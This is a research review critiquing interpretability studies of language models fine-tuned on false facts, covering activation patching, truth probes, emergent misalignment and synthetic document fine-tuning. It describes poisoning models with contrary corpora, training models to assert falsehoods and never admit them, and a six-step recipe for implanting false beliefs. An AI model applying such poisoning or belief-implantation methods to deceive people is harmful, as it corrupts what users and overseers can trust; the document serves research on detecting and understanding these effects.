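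A high CKA value rules out wholesale damage, but every answer could still have reversed. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state distinguishes true answers from false ones, and training multiplies that coordinate by −1 while leaving the rest alone. Every pair of inputs remains exactly as similar as before, so CKA is exactly 1. CKA therefore does not detect this reversal, just as it does not detect the common shift that Palit and colleagues described.

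The early dip doesn't fit the account of a late collapse. It was also puzzlingly larger at a ratio of 1.0 than at any lower ratio, by a wide margin even over 0.9, although those two runs had nearly the same false content. Chance differences between training runs might explain this. The researchers report no CKA values for their unpoisoned run, so training on short, repetitive items could account for part of either dip.

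### Removing attention heads

Each layer contains several attention *heads*, which read from earlier tokens independently of one another. Churina and colleagues disabled the heads one at a time and measured how the gap between the two answers changed. They treat the results as their main evidence for where the false answer takes over. A few heads had large effects. In the 3B model these were concentrated in the later layers, but in the 0.5B model some were much earlier, including in layer 1.

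This identifies heads that the poisoned model uses to favor the false answer, but training may not have changed those heads. A late head may still retrieve whatever the state at "France" contains, as it did before training, and output Marseille because that state has changed. Disabling the head would then have a large effect even though the false fact is stored elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that attention heads can stay the same while recall fails. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that when a model was fine-tuned on facts about new people, its recall of facts about the old ones quickly collapsed, but its attention patterns stayed remarkably stable. The model still attended to the same tokens but retrieved different information. The new facts didn't contradict the old ones, so we can't assume that attention would stay as stable after fine-tuning on text that contradicts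 what the model had learned. Comparing each head's effect in the clean and poisoned models would show whether the important heads had changed.

### Copying clean states into a poisoned model

Churina and colleagues also patched states from a clean model into the poisoned one, one layer at a time, always at the last token. Patching early layers had almost no effect. The effect grew in later layers and peaked in layers 19–24 of the 24-layer 0.5B model and layers 29–36 of the 3B model. Patching a single layer corrected up to 56.8% of the flipped answers.

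The late peak is almost guaranteed by the method. The last layer's state at the last token is all that the output layer uses to predict the next token. If we replace it with the clean state, the logits become

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(h_{36}^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $W_U$ holds the output weights and norm is the final normalization. Nothing from the poisoned layers appears in this formula. Unless training has also altered $W_U$ or the normalization, the patched model must give the clean model's answer, wherever the false fact is stored.

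By contrast, a patch at layer 10 leaves 26 poisoned layers still to run, and they can read from poisoned states at every other token. Higher patches leave less of the poisoned computation, so we should expect the curve to rise toward the top layers for any change in a model's behaviour.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows a similar curve in a model that was not trained on false statements. The researchers told the model not to use a certain word, then patched in states from a run without that instruction. When the model had obeyed, patches in layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, while a patch at layer 27, the last layer, raised it by 0.38. The early patches had little effect because later layers could still read the instruction from other tokens.

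Patching whole states can also make a process appear to happen later than it does. According to *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), the method reveals only the latest layer at which an intervention succeeds. In the paper's whole-state patching of Llama 3.1 8B, the model seemed to bring in its remembered answer mainly after layer 18, but tests of individual attention components placed most of this process in layers 13 to 18.

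As a robustness check, Churina and colleagues report that replacing three neighbouring layers at once was not consistently better than replacing the best single layer. This probably doesn't test robustness. If each patch replaces the entire state, the third patch overwrites the effects of the first two, and for a one-token answer, patching all three layers is identical to patching only the top one.

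The rescue rate's limit of 56.8% is more surprising, because a patch at the last layer should restore the clean model's answer every time. Training may have changed the output weights so that they favour the false answer even when given a clean state. Or the clean model may not have favoured the true answer on all of these questions. The rescue rate is hard to interpret without the clean model's own score, which is the most that patching could recover if the output weights hadn't changed.

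### Were strong falsehoods harder to rescue?

The poisoned model's preference and the largest gain from patching had a correlation of −0.74 in the 3B model and −0.58 in the 0.5B model. In the researchers' plot, a more negative preference means a stronger falsehood, so patching produced larger gains where the falsehood was stronger. They report the opposite, that strongly held false answers resisted patching more.

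Even this is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Let $b$ be a question's preference in the poisoned model and $c$ its preference after patching. The gain is $c-b$, so a low $b$ automatically makes for a large gain. If $b$ and $c$ are unrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_c$, the correlation between $b$ and the gain is

$$r=-\frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2}}$$

With equal standard deviations this is −0.71, close to the reported value. Strong falsehoods could still be harder to *rescue*, since a question at −10 needs a gain of 10 to reach zero and one at −2 needs only 2, but the correlation doesn't measure rescue rates.

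The same caution applies to comparing model sizes. Patching the best layer gave an average gain of about 4.3 in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 0.5B model. The larger gain may only mean that poisoning had moved the 3B model further from its clean state, leaving more for a patch to restore.

### Replaced, or overridden near the output

None of the four measurements distinguishes a fact that has been replaced from one that is still stored but that the last layers override. Patching at the subject's tokens could distinguish them. The table gives the simplest predictions for a model trained to say that Marseille is the capital of France.

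| Patch | If Marseille has replaced Paris in the state at "France" | If late layers override an intact Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Clean states at "France" into the poisoned model | Paris returns | Marseille stays |
| Poisoned states at "France" into the clean model | Marseille appears | Paris stays |
| Clean last-layer state at the last token into the poisoned model | Paris returns | Paris returns |

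Churina and colleagues ran the test in the bottom row, where both accounts predict the same result. A successful patch at the last token in the middle layers would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the poisoned upper layers, which run afterwards, did not override it.

The predictions assume that the model retrieves the fact at one place. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) contradicts this assumption. If the clean model can also recall Paris at the last token, the middle row would still show Paris after the state at "France" had changed. A convincing study would therefore test many positions and components, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did for letter counting. That study patched layers, single heads and feed-forward sublayers (the parts of a layer that process each token separately)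 at every token position.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) swapped weights instead of hidden states. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights while it processed selected tokens, so everything computed beforehand stayed in place. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, on facts about which actors appeared together. One dataset shuffled real films and real actors, which makes it a small contrary corpus.

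Switching weights at only two places, the first actor's name and the last token, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while switching them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. For Llama 3 and Gemma, most of the effect at the last token came from the feed-forward sublayers in the final quarter of the network and from the attention output matrices. The pattern was much the same whether the facts were new or contradicted old ones.

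Fine-tuning can therefore write a false fact both at the subject and near the output, and patching only at the last token examines only one of these places. It is less clear what happened to the old fact, because Nief and colleagues counted a success whenever the trained answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and the original answer could have been among them too. Researchers could also reverse the method by restoring the original weights at chosen tokens of a poisoned model, to see where the false answer depends on the fine-tuned weights.

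Evidence of an old answer near the output comes from *knowledge editing*, which changes a model's weights to alter one chosen fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that edited models often revert to the old answer when the prompt mentions it first. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every plain prompt, but reverted on 29% to 49% of prompts that first mentioned the old one. These rates overstate how common reversion is, because the researchers built their test set from cases that had already shown it.

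They then traced the reversal in models edited with ROME and MEMIT, two methods that alter a few feed-forward matrices. In the early layers, the new answer ranked above the old one at the subject. In the later layers, certain attention heads brought the old answer back at the last token. The edit had therefore changed the subject's state before the old answer returned, which is the opposite of an intact fact being overridden in the final layers. This order makes sense for these methods because they leave the attention heads unchanged, whereas training on a corpus can change every layer. The heads may also have copied the old answer from the prompt, although Xie and colleagues found traces of it in the heads' own weights.

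### Features that outlast their readout

In one well-studied case, the top of a network fails while the layers below keep their information. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks. The "head" in the title is the final layer, which assigns labels and is unrelated to attention heads. The "features" are the hidden states that layer takes as input.

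*Shallow forgetting* is the loss of accuracy in the network's own answers on an old task. Measuring *deep forgetting* means freezing the network's features, training a new linear classifier on them with the correct labels, and comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier trained the same way when the network had just learned the task. If the network's answers are wrong but the new classifier is still accurate, the features still separate the old categories and only the readout has failed.

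When the researchers mixed stored examples of old tasks into later training, a small number was enough to keep the features separable. Restoring the network's own answers took far more examples, and the gap between the two closed only when nearly all the old data were included. With few examples, many different boundaries between two categories fit the stored images perfectly, and the one that training picks may misclassify most of the other images. Networks that began from a pretrained model showed almost no deep forgetting.

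Their theory also predicts how the remaining information fades. Late in training, updates affect only the directions that the current categories use. What the network retains of an old category lies outside those directions, where its average feature vector follows

$$\mu(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^{t-t_0}\,\mu(t_0)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Without weight decay, the trace stays the same. With the learning rate of 0.0001 that Churina and colleagues used and a typical weight decay of 0.01, the trace would shrink by only about 1% in 12,000 steps. If language models behaved the same way, weight decay would be far too slow to erase old facts during a short fine-tuning run.

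The comparison is limited because the old image categories disappeared from training but were never relabelled. A contrary corpus repeatedly gives a different answer to questions about the old fact, so its updates act on the directions that the fact uses.

Separable features are also weaker evidence of retained knowledge for facts than for images. A photograph of a cat contains the evidence that it shows a cat, so features that separate cats from dogs preserve most of what the task needs, but the words "capital of France" contain no evidence that the answer is Paris. A poisoned model can keep its internal states for France and Peru distinct while linking France to Marseille. A new classifier trained on those states with the correct capitals would still score well, because its training labels supplied the link. To show that the model itself retains the fact, a classifier has to pick out the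 true answer for facts that were not in its training set.

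## Whether the model still represents the truth it no longer states

Researchers can test whether a fact survives in the model by training a truth probe on statements about other subjects, such as cities or Spanish words, and then applying it to the true and false versions of the fact. The probe is never given the answer, so if it reliably scores 79 above 78 as gold's atomic number, that information must come from the model. It is harder to show that the probe detects truth rather than something that happened to accompany truth in its training set.

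### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states most likely to contain a judgement about a whole statement. In their patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto, states in three places affected the model's verdict: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and where the model was about to answer. They chose the second group because those states come after the model has processed the whole statement but don't yet directly encode its reply. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they used the state at the full stop in layer 15.

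They then subtracted the overall average from every state and used the difference-of-means probe, which scores a statement with hidden state $h$ by $\theta^{\top} h$, where $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$ is the average state of true statements minus that of false ones. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and the averages were (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones. Then $\theta = (4, 0)$, so the second coordinate, which might encode the topic, doesn't affect the score. But if most of the true statements were about cities and most of the false ones about companies, the averages might be (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Then $\theta$ would be (4, 2), and the score would depend partly on the topic.

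Marks and Tegmark instead use the score $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ for new statements of the same kind as the training set. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states around their own group's average, so the score gives less weight to directions in which the states vary for reasons other than truth.

One test of whether the model uses the direction $\theta$ adds it to the hidden states of false statements and measures how far the model's verdict moves toward "TRUE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. A direction taken from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on statements about Spanish words. *Logistic regression*, which chooses the weights that best separate the training examples, gave a direction with an effect of only 0.33, although it classified statements about as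 accurately.

The researchers also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on sets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must have detected more than likelihood. But adding the difference-of-means direction for probable text still had an effect of 0.70, so a direction can change a model's verdicts without detecting truth well.

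Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so their probes can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed. After a model is fine-tuned on false claims, this confound could mislead a probe, just as the likelihood of the text could.

Probes also transfer badly if their training set is too narrow. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Their logistic regression probe was 82% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, and ten examples from each dataset were enough. This is good evidence that a model's representations of truth share something across subjects, but a probe that is wrong about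 30% of the time is too inaccurate to establish whether one particular fact has survived.

### Truthful for Alice, wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a model can keep a truth it doesn't state. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did. For example, when the prompt names Bob, the models are trained to treat a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, and to place a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

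The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's answer coincide. A probe could therefore have learned to detect either one. They then applied it to Bob's questions, where the two differ, and measured success by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To express the result as a share of what was possible, they calculated

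$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's errors, and the ceiling, set by a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. When trained on easy questions from Alice and tested on hard ones from Bob, the method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

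The results depended heavily on which layer was probed. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. A researcher who examined only the late layers could conclude that the model no longer represented the truth when it was still available in the middle layers.

These results apply only partly to contrary training. Mallen and colleagues kept training the model on correct answers for Alice, which rewarded keeping the truth available. Training on a contrary corpus that never states the truth gives no such reward. Two of the tasks most like ordinary factual recall also provide little evidence, because the models hardly learned Bob's errors about capitals and book authors. For capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. The hemisphere task was more informative because its gap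 was wider, from 0.53 to 0.87, and a logistic probe recovered 90% of it.

### Training on answers of graded wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied truth probes to models trained only on false answers, aiming to explain *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues used this term in 2025 for their finding that a model trained on harmful data in one narrow domain can start to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether false but harmless answers have the same effect, and whether the effect depends on how strongly the model represents those answers as false.

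The questions came from four domains: arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question and then rewrote it three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In their examples, which come from the small Qwen2.5-7B model, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at level 1, in London at level 3 and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level 5. The level 1 example is already plainly false, so the scale measures how absurd an answer is as well as whether it is wrong.

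The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B on each level of wrongness, and trained controls on correct answers. They then gave each model two sets of questions unrelated to its training, one from Betley and colleagues and one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four domains, misalignment after training correlated with how little the original model had believed the training answers, at above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on AISI's. But there were only five levels per domain, so anything else that increased with wrongness would correlate with misalignment about as well.

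A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause, because the small losses on MMLU didn't follow the degree of wrongness.

The researchers tested each model's knowledge in three ways, all using new questions from the domain it had trained on. As mentioned earlier, the model's own answers were about as wrong as its training data, but its probabilities still favoured the true answer when it had to choose between that and one false answer from each level. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly the truth probe separated answers of that level from the truth.

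The multiple-choice result shows that the model could still identify correct answers after training, but the format made this easier. The test showed the model the true answer, and it asked for a single letter, whereas the training answers were full sentences, so the false answers might not have carried over. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the hockey answer flipped in multiple choice only when nine tenths of the training text was false. For arithmetic, a model can also find the right option by solving the problem, so a correct choice is better evidence that it can still calculate than that it retains the fact.

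### Twelve single facts

The second experiment is closer to an ordinary knowledge update. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true, with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the truth probe. The other eight scored 0.4 or less and concerned events after the model's original training ended.

For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that assumed neither version of events. One false claim was that Britain had voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union. Some of the questions for this claim were directly about the referendum, while others involved only its consequences, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

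A model then answered these questions under one of three prompts. For the true control, the prompt described what had really happened. For the *instructed-false* set, it told the model that it answers questions on this topic incorrectly, bases its answers on the false claim and never admits that the claim is false. For the *immersive-false* set, it described a world in which the claim was true, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this. The researchers deleted the prompts and trained Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and answers alone, so it never saw an instruction to assert something false and could learn only from differences in the answers.

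All the models trained on instructed-false answers stated the false fact, but they differed in surviving belief, which is how far the probe still scored the true version above the false one. Models with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation across facts of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. A false claim about Pluto caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. When the researchers later compare the two kinds of false training, they again report 0.96, this time with Pluto excluded, so the first figure may also exclude it.

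The correlation of 0.77 is based on only twelve facts. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.35 to 0.93, so some positive relationship is likely, but its strength is uncertain.

On AISI's questions, immersive-false training caused less misalignment than the other method for 11 of the 12 facts, and the two methods caused equal amounts for the other, a claim about mitochondria. On Betley's questions, immersive-false training caused less misalignment for all 12. The difference was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was close to zero for three of the others.

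Most models trained on the immersive answers ended with a surviving belief below zero, which means the probe scored the false version higher than the true one. By this measure, the false fact replaced the true one in most of these models, while some models trained on the instructed answers still represented the truth. Both kinds of model stated the same falsehood, so no one could have told them apart from their answers alone.

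Safety filters would not have caught the data that caused more misalignment. Llama Guard, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of the false sets the researchers screened, compared with 76% of a set of bad medical advice.

### Two experiments with opposite probe results

The two experiments agree less than Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest. With graded answers, misalignment was highest where the probe separated the trained answers from the truth least clearly, but with single facts it was highest where the probe separated them most clearly.

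The researchers attribute misalignment in both experiments to "internal inconsistency", but they use the term for different conflicts. In the graded experiment, the multiple-choice probabilities favour the truth, but the probe no longer distinguishes it well. In the single-fact experiment, the model gives false answers while the probe still favours the truth. If a large probe margin caused misalignment, the models trained on the most absurd answers should have been the least misaligned.

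The probe may have worked less well in the graded experiment. Training on more than a thousand wrong answers in a domain could change how the model represents truth in general, while training on one false fact might leave that representation mostly intact. The multiple-choice results support this explanation, since the models could still identify the truth. To test it, researchers could apply the probe to true and false statements about subjects that the training didn't cover. If the probe separated those less well too, its lower reliability would explain part of the fall in the graded experiment.

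The model's belief before training may explain the results more simply. In the graded experiment, the original model's disbelief predicted misalignment. The single-fact analysis uses belief after training, but a fact that starts with a large margin would probably also end with a larger one. Surviving belief might then predict misalignment only because it reflects how false the claim seemed before training. Comparing the two margins as predictors across the 12 facts would help show which matters more.

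But initial disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because the instructed and immersive sets contradicted the same facts in the same original model but caused different amounts of misalignment.

### Does the surviving truth cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that a model becomes misaligned because it asserts something it still represents as false. Their best evidence is the comparison between instructed and immersive answers, because it holds the fact constant. But the two conditions differ in their training text as well as in what the model still believes, and the text could affect misalignment directly.

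The prompt for the instructed answers assigned the role of a model that gives wrong answers and hides that they are wrong. Some signs of that role may have remained in the answers after the prompt was deleted. A classifier that only counted words distinguished instructed from immersive answers with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 60% on a fact it hadn't trained on, so most of the differences it used were specific to each fact.

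The researchers also looked for character traits using *persona vectors*, directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. In the main text they report that these vectors don't distinguish the two sets, but their appendix shows that instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others, for all seven facts tested. The model may therefore have learned a compliant or deceptive role from the answers, which could make it misaligned whether or not it still represents the true fact.

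Surviving belief also does not fully explain why the two methods differ in misalignment. When models had the same level of surviving belief, instructed training caused more misalignment than immersive training.

The eight facts that the researchers discarded could provide a better test. The original model had not learned about those events, so false answers about them would not conflict with any belief it already had. If the instructed answers still caused misalignment, the role would be a more likely cause than the conflict. Researchers could also give one model the false belief first, then train it and a model that still has the true belief on the same instructed answers, so that only the belief would differ.

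The study used only Qwen and Gemma models and trained them all with LoRA. Probes might have more trouble finding the truth after full training, since Mallen and colleagues' best method recovered 76% of the gap in models trained with LoRA and 69% in models whose weights they trained in full.

### When a probe detects the training itself

A probe can also separate hidden states perfectly without detecting anything about truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the two versions' hidden states apart. AUC was 0.162 to 0.275 higher than with the same procedure on the original models.

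| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Two controls with unrelated data | After rewording the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72–0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The probe's results do not establish that training on falsehoods made the models represent truth more clearly. Before fine-tuning there was only one model, so the probe could use only the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Afterwards there were two, and the probe could succeed by identifying which model had produced the state.

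Zolfaghari trained two control models on random data unrelated to the distinction between correct and incorrect answers. A probe could still tell their states apart almost perfectly from the first layer on, as the fourth column shows, so LoRA training leaves a recognisable trace whatever the data contain.

Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This argument is weak because each pair of fine-tuned models may differ in its own direction. The direction that separates the honest model from the dishonest one could therefore be a training trace even if it is nearly orthogonal to the direction that separates the two controls.

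The last column shows that the probe's AUC fell almost to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. A trace present in every hidden state should have survived rewording, so the probe must also have relied on something in the wording. Its near-perfect score before the rewording is therefore poor evidence of a general representation of truth. Zolfaghari draws a similar conclusion, and warns that separability shows only that training reorganised the hidden states around the trained distinction. It doesn't show that the model keeps a correct answer and suppresses it.

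Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' measure avoids the most basic form of this error because it compares true and false statements *within* one model. Suppose that training adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state. With a linear score, the margin becomes

$$\theta^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{true}} + c) - \theta^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{false}} + c) = \theta^{\top}(\bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}})$$

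where $\bar h_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{false}}$ are the average states for the two versions of the fact. The added vector cancels out. In a comparison between two models, by contrast, a vector like $c$ could be the whole signal.

### Fitting the instrument again after training

The within-model margin can still be inaccurate if training changes the direction that separates true statements from false ones. If the direction turns by 60 degrees and the separation along it stays the same, a probe fitted before training measures only $\cos 60° = 0.5$ of the original margin. The model would seem to have lost half of the belief, although it still separates the statements as widely as before.

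*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of this kind from the training that turns models into chat assistants. The paper tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth could detect *sycophantic lying*, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 after this training. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together still performed well on the chat model, so the information was available but the narrower probes missed it.

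Researchers should test the fine-tuned model with both the original probe and a probe refitted on that model. If only the refitted probe separates true from false, the information has probably moved within the model. But the refitted probe might detect a trace of the fine-tuning instead of the truth. The statements used to fit it should therefore leave out the contested fact and anything else the fine-tuning corpus covered, and a matched truthful control should go through the same procedure.

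*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a check of this kind, using a lens instead of a truth probe. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They then wanted to know whether the model still recognised a false claim as false internally. The *Jacobian lens* they used is a refinement of the logit lens. At each layer $\ell$, it multiplies the hidden state by a fitted matrix $J_\ell$, which approximates the effect of the remaining layers, before applying the final normalisation and the output weights $W_U$:

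$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

For each token, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. At the end of a tagged claim, the original model averaged 0.534 such words if the claim was false and 0.007 if it was true. After training, the averages were 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones. A model trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.006 such words for that fact, but still averaged 0.324 for other false facts.

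The lens was fitted on the original model, so it might just have been unable to read the hidden states after training. But when it was refitted on each trained model, the difference between false and true claims was still at most 0.004, so an outdated lens can't explain the result.

They also tested whether the lens could still detect falsity in the trained models by putting false statements from Marks and Tegmark in the prompt without tags. The trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity words, compared with nearly zero for the same statements inside the tags. The lens could still detect some falsity, so the near-zero count for tagged claims is meaningful. But the original model had averaged 1.74 for the untagged statements, so training had also weakened the signal for those. A low count is also weaker evidence than a positive sign of belief, since a model that didn't assess a claim at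 all would produce the same result.

The lens was useful partly because the behavioural evidence had become harder to trust. In a later stage of training, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on a tagged claim without mentioning the prompt, which was also how they mainly measured belief from behaviour. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. The lens reading was less exposed to this problem because it wasn't part of the reward.

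Finally, they compared the lens with a test in which a user twice told the model that its claim was wrong. The original model kept to the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the two trained versions did so in 47% and 55%. So the trained versions, which had lower falsity readings, kept to their claims more firmly than the original. The lens and the test agreed much less consistently on individual facts. Before the reward training, a fact's falsity reading had almost no relationship with how often the model kept to it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Afterwards, the model kept to facts with higher readings less often (−0.37). The correlation between surviving belief and misalignment depends on this harder kind of measurement, because the probe has to rank 12 facts across models that all had similar training.

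## When a false claim is believed deeply: coherent documents and plausibility

In the experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the false fact replaced the true one most often when the training answers came from a description of a world where the false fact was true. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary web text.

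In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the method and tested how firmly it implants a claim. They had safety research in mind, such as replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with harmless errors. They took most of the procedure from two earlier research teams and added a revision step and a set of tests for belief.

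### From a false world to a training corpus

Suppose the false claim is that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers prepare a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. They reduce the description to a set of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists the types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and turns each type into specific ideas.
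4. The model writes several documents for each idea.
5. The model criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.
6. The researchers train the target model on the documents with the usual next-token objective, often after mixing in ordinary web text.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts greatly strengthened the implanted belief. In a June 2025 correction, they explained that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Much of the original benefit had probably come from removing contradictions. The forum post *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* recommends starting with about five documents, reading them for mistakes and correcting the description before generating more.

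Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method for the most thorough study of implanted beliefs so far. They trained on 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, about 20 million tokens in all, and added 40,000 ordinary web documents. Churina and colleagues used less than an eightieth as much text per fact, even on the highest estimate.

They also put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document and didn't train the model to predict the tag. Without the tag and the web text, models brought up the implanted subject in answers to unrelated questions. One model had learned a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The tag gives the model a cue for when to raise the subject, but the model also expresses the belief in conversations without the tag.

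### Twenty-four claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims into four classes by how plausible they expected each claim would be to a model. The *cutoff* in the table is the date the model's original training data ends.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
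| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first class can't show that training overwrote a true fact, because the model had none to begin with. The original model often favoured the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events and it seemed more likely that those events had never happened.

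They implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B using LoRA and compared this method with two others. For *prompting*, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For *direct editing*, they used AlphaEdit, which alters selected weight matrices to link a subject to a new object.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It suits short replacements, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome, but each universe context runs to several paragraphs. The researchers had to split each context into single-sentence claims, and AlphaEdit worked worse when those sentences contained long phrases. Its poor results therefore don't show that direct editing fails on simple facts.

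### Using a claim without being asked about it

A model that only repeats a sentence won't use it to solve other problems. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used the false claim in three kinds of task. They gave the models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better.

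Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false claims at high rates in the practical tasks, except the egregious ones. Both also applied the claims in the indirect questions and estimates, while directly edited models mostly didn't. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the model trained on this claim built Fibonacci ratios into its code and cited the fictional researcher from the universe context. Training on the false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

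These rates cover only the answers that clearly accepted or rejected the claim, because the researchers discarded ambiguous ones. A model that rarely used the claim could still score highly.

The models trained on English documents gave the false version as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English when asked open questions. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, by contrast, models asked in Russian mostly stopped giving the true answer without starting to give the false one. Those models had at most a tenth as many parameters and were trained on short items, so either the size of the model or the variety of the text could explain the difference.

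*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a much narrower effect. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' sentiment on direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. The kind of claim may matter. A recipe has to give some oven temperature, but a more negative view of factory farming doesn't settle what a model should do in a given task.

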